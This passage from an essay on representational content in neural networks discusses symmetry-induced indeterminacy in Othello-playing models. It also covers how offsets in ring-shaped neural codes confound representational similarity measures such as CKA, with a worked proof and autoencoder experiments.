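The network's mistakes don't show this either. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability of an illegal move from the network trained on random games rose slowly during a game and reached 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish all three kinds from legal moves. But we can state each of these rules without naming a particular square, so a move that breaks a rule under one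 assignment breaks the same rule under the other three.

The missing information can come from the researchers, as it did in an experiment with scrambled names. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version called Iago, which has the same rules but different tokens for the squares. The directions for corresponding squares in the two games had an average cosine of about 0.03, but the best rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The researchers found the rotation by specifying which squares corresponded. Without this information, a search could find four equally good matches if the network's arrangement of the squares is as symmetrical as the game.

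### Opening habits and real boards

Human players do not choose their first moves at random. Rose writes in *4 intro to openings* that the four first moves are equivalent in theory, but that most experts always play the same one because familiar positions are easier to recognise. Rose always plays f5.

Li and colleagues used two collections of championship games, and 132,921 of the 140,526 games came from the French Othello Federation. Every game in the Federation's database starts with f5, perhaps because someone reoriented the records to match. Of the four symmetries, only the identity leaves f5 in place. So if the target is Othello as these records present it, only one assignment makes f5 the usual first move.

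To test whether the network was just memorising games, Li and colleagues took a set of random games and removed every one that began with a particular first move. The network still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time. The removal also broke the set's symmetry, because with one of the four openings missing, no symmetry except the identity preserves the set.

The network trained on championship games had better evidence for telling the squares apart but learned the board less reliably. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Vafa and colleagues in which such a network could predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

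A connection to a real board would settle more directly which square each token stands for. Suppose the token for f5 makes a robot arm put a disc on a particular square of a real board. If meaning depends on causes or use, there is then good reason to say that the token stands for that square, and the rules of the game determine the squares for the other tokens. Connecting only the token for a1 would leave two possible assignments, because reflecting the board in the a1–h8 diagonal keeps a1 in place. We would need a second connection, to a square off that diagonal.

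The network trained on random games does have some causal connections. The program that generated the games recorded each square in a separate part of memory, and a causal theorist could say that the token for f5 stands for the part that recorded f5. But this doesn't connect the token to a square on a physical board. Two players sitting on opposite sides of a board see it rotated half a turn from each other's view, and nothing in the training favours either view.

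The argument for indeterminacy here depends on the premise that only the structure of the game helps determine which square a token stands for. If tokens stand for squares on physical boards, the premise seems true of this network, so there may be no fact about which of the four assignments is right. This indeterminacy is harmless, because the network predicts legal moves equally well under all four.

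### Four neurons around a circle

In Othello, we looked for different targets for a single network. Symmetry can also let several networks represent the same inputs with different codes. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with a layer of four neurons that represents a point on a circle, such as the direction of an arrow.

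Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the four are 90 degrees apart. Neuron *i* prefers

*θ<sub>i</sub>* = 90° × (*i* − 1) + *φ*

where *φ* is an offset that turns the whole set. For an arrow at angle *x*, its activation is

*h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = ReLU(cos(*x* − *θ<sub>i</sub>*))

A neuron is therefore most active when the arrow points in its preferred direction, and inactive when the arrow is 90 degrees or more away. Each neuron covers half the circle, and at least four neurons are needed to represent every direction faithfully.

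For offsets from 0 to 90 degrees, an arrow at 0 degrees produces the activation vector (cos *φ*, 0, 0, sin *φ*), and an arrow at 90 degrees produces (sin *φ*, cos *φ*, 0, 0). Only the first neuron is active for both, so the dot product of the two vectors is sin *φ* cos *φ*. Both vectors have length 1, so this is also their cosine similarity:

| Offset *φ* | Arrow at 0° | Arrow at 90° | Similarity |
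|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) | 0.43 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

The two arrows are always at right angles, but the similarity between their vectors can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A later layer can still recover the direction perfectly by multiplying each neuron's activation by an arrow of length 1 in that neuron's preferred direction and adding the results. With an offset of 45 degrees, an arrow at 0 degrees equally activates the neurons that prefer 45 and 315 degrees, so the sum points to 0 degrees.

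### Why every offset works equally well

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a more general result, which applies to other codes and other symmetries. Let *h* be the code, *f* the reader and *t*(*x*) the right answer for input *x*. Let ℓ measure how bad an answer is, and let *g* be a symmetry, such as turning every arrow by 30 degrees. The proof needs three conditions:

1. Applying *g* doesn't change how often each input occurs. For arrows, this holds if all directions are equally likely.
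2. The right answer changes with the input, so that *t*(*gx*) = *g t*(*x*).
3. Applying *g* to both the right answer and the network's answer doesn't change the size of the error, so that ℓ(*ga*, *gb*) = ℓ(*a*, *b*).

The turned network responds to *x* as the original responded to *g*<sup>−1</sup>*x*, and its reader applies *g* to the original reader's answer. Its average error is therefore the average over all inputs *x* of

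ℓ(*t*(*x*), *g f*(*h*(*g*<sup>−1</sup>*x*)))

We can write each input as *x* = *gx*′. By the first condition, averaging over *x*′ gives the same result as averaging over *x*, so the average error is the average of

ℓ(*t*(*gx*′), *g f*(*h*(*x*′))) = ℓ(*g t*(*x*′), *g f*(*h*(*x*′))) = ℓ(*t*(*x*′), *f*(*h*(*x*′)))

which is the original network's average error. For example, suppose the original network reports 12 degrees for an arrow at 10 degrees. If we turn the code and the reader by 30 degrees, the network reports 42 degrees for an arrow at 40, and the error is still 2 degrees.

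Random noise in the neurons doesn't change the result as long as the noise depends only on how strongly each neuron responds. But the result covers only tasks that respect the symmetry. If some directions are special in a task, as when it matters whether a picture is upright, one offset may work better than another, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the task can then determine the offset.

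### Why the codes are not rotations of each other

Turning the preferred directions is different from turning the axes of a layer. A rotation of activation space, such as the one engineers apply to the residual stream, preserves the dot product of any two activation vectors. The activation vectors for arrows at 0 and 90 degrees have a dot product of 0 with one offset of the preferred directions and 1/2 with another, so no rotation can turn one code into the other.

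A stretch can't do it either, because stretches are linear maps, and all linear maps preserve weighted sums. With an offset of zero, an arrow at 45 degrees produces (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which is 0.71 times the vector for 0 degrees plus 0.71 times the vector for 90 degrees. With an offset of 45 degrees, the same weighted sum is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), but the arrow at 45 degrees produces (1, 0, 0, 0).

As an arrow turns through a full circle, its activation vector follows the same closed path for every offset. Changing the offset slides each direction to a different point on that path. On a perfectly round path, sliding all the points by the same amount would preserve the angles between them, but this path bends where one neuron becomes active and another becomes inactive, so some of the angles change.

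With more neurons, the path becomes rounder. If each neuron still covers half the circle, the similarity for arrows at right angles varies across offsets by 0.5 with four neurons, about 0.10 with eight and about 0.02 with sixteen. But many neurons don't guarantee a round path. In some of the researchers' experiments, training left 15 neurons with only four preferred directions among them, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. In the first kind of experiment, the shared offset also drifted as training continued.

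### Networks trained on rotated images

To test the idea on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character from a Japanese dataset. Although nobody had assigned preferred angles to the hidden neurons, each came to respond to a range of angles, and together these ranges roughly covered the circle.

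The researchers estimated each network's offset from its neurons' responses. In networks with 15 active neurons, the size of the offset had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity between the vectors for two copies 25 degrees apart. Its correlation with the error in reproducing the images was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. CKA, a common measure for comparing networks, uses these tables of similarities. The more two networks' offsets differed, the lower their CKA score was (correlation −0.91).

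The researchers also examined three general-purpose image models, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2. The similarities among a model's vectors for rotated copies of an image depended on the angle of the first copy. The researchers present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models. They don't claim the different arrangements would work equally well, because recognising an object probably depends on which way up it is.

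Laakso and Cottrell would have to say that two autoencoders with different offsets represent the angles differently, because the distances between their points differ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth conclude only that such differences need not affect how well a network performs tasks that respect the symmetry, not that either network's content is indeterminate.

### Which code a network has and what it represents

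If training and the task treat every direction alike, chance may be the best explanation for why a network ended up with one offset instead of another. But we can still investigate what its activation vectors stand for by showing the network arrows at different angles and recording its activations.

With an offset of zero, only an arrow at 0 degrees produces (1, 0, 0, 0), and with an offset of 45 degrees, only an arrow at 45 degrees does. So on a causal theory, the same vector stands for different directions in the two networks, much as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Each language's use of the word may be a historical accident, but the word's meaning in each is still clear.

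The reader's weights support the same answer. If we changed the offset from 0 to 45 degrees and kept the old reader, the network would output 0 degrees for an arrow at 45. We can call this an error only if there is a fact about what the output stands for, and the reader's past use provides that fact.

An argument from these results to indeterminate content would have to assume that a code represents nothing definite if training could just as easily have produced another. The four-neuron network is a counterexample to this assumption, at least for anyone who thinks causes or use help determine content. A network whose offset drifts during training is more complicated, because anyone who holds a historical theory of content has to decide how much weight to give its earlier uses. Even then, we can say which direction produces each vector at any moment.

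### How far the indeterminacy reaches

Suppose we judge an assignment of directions to vectors only by how well the relations among the vectors match the relations among the directions, ignoring causes, use and history. Then we can turn every direction by the same angle, or reflect them all, and the match will be exactly as good. If (1, 0, 0, 0) stood for 0 degrees on one assignment, it could stand for 45 degrees on another. These assignments would differ only in which way each arrow points and which way round is clockwise. The angle between any two arrows would be the same on all of them.

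The Othello network's assignments have even more in common. The four symmetries divide the 64 squares into 20 groups, 12 with four squares and eight with two, and a square can trade places only within its group. The vector for a1 could stand for h8 but not for h1, which is also a corner, because White's two starting discs are on the diagonal from a1 to h8 and Black's are on the diagonal from h1 to a8. No symmetry exchanges the two players' discs either, because Black moves first.

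The same symmetry also has to apply to the whole board, so there are only four assignments. If we could apply a different symmetry to each group of squares, there would be 4<sup>12</sup> × 2<sup>8</sup>, or more than four billion. In all four possible assignments, the vectors for f5 and e5 stand for neighbouring squares, and the vector for a1 stands for a corner at one end of the diagonal where White started.
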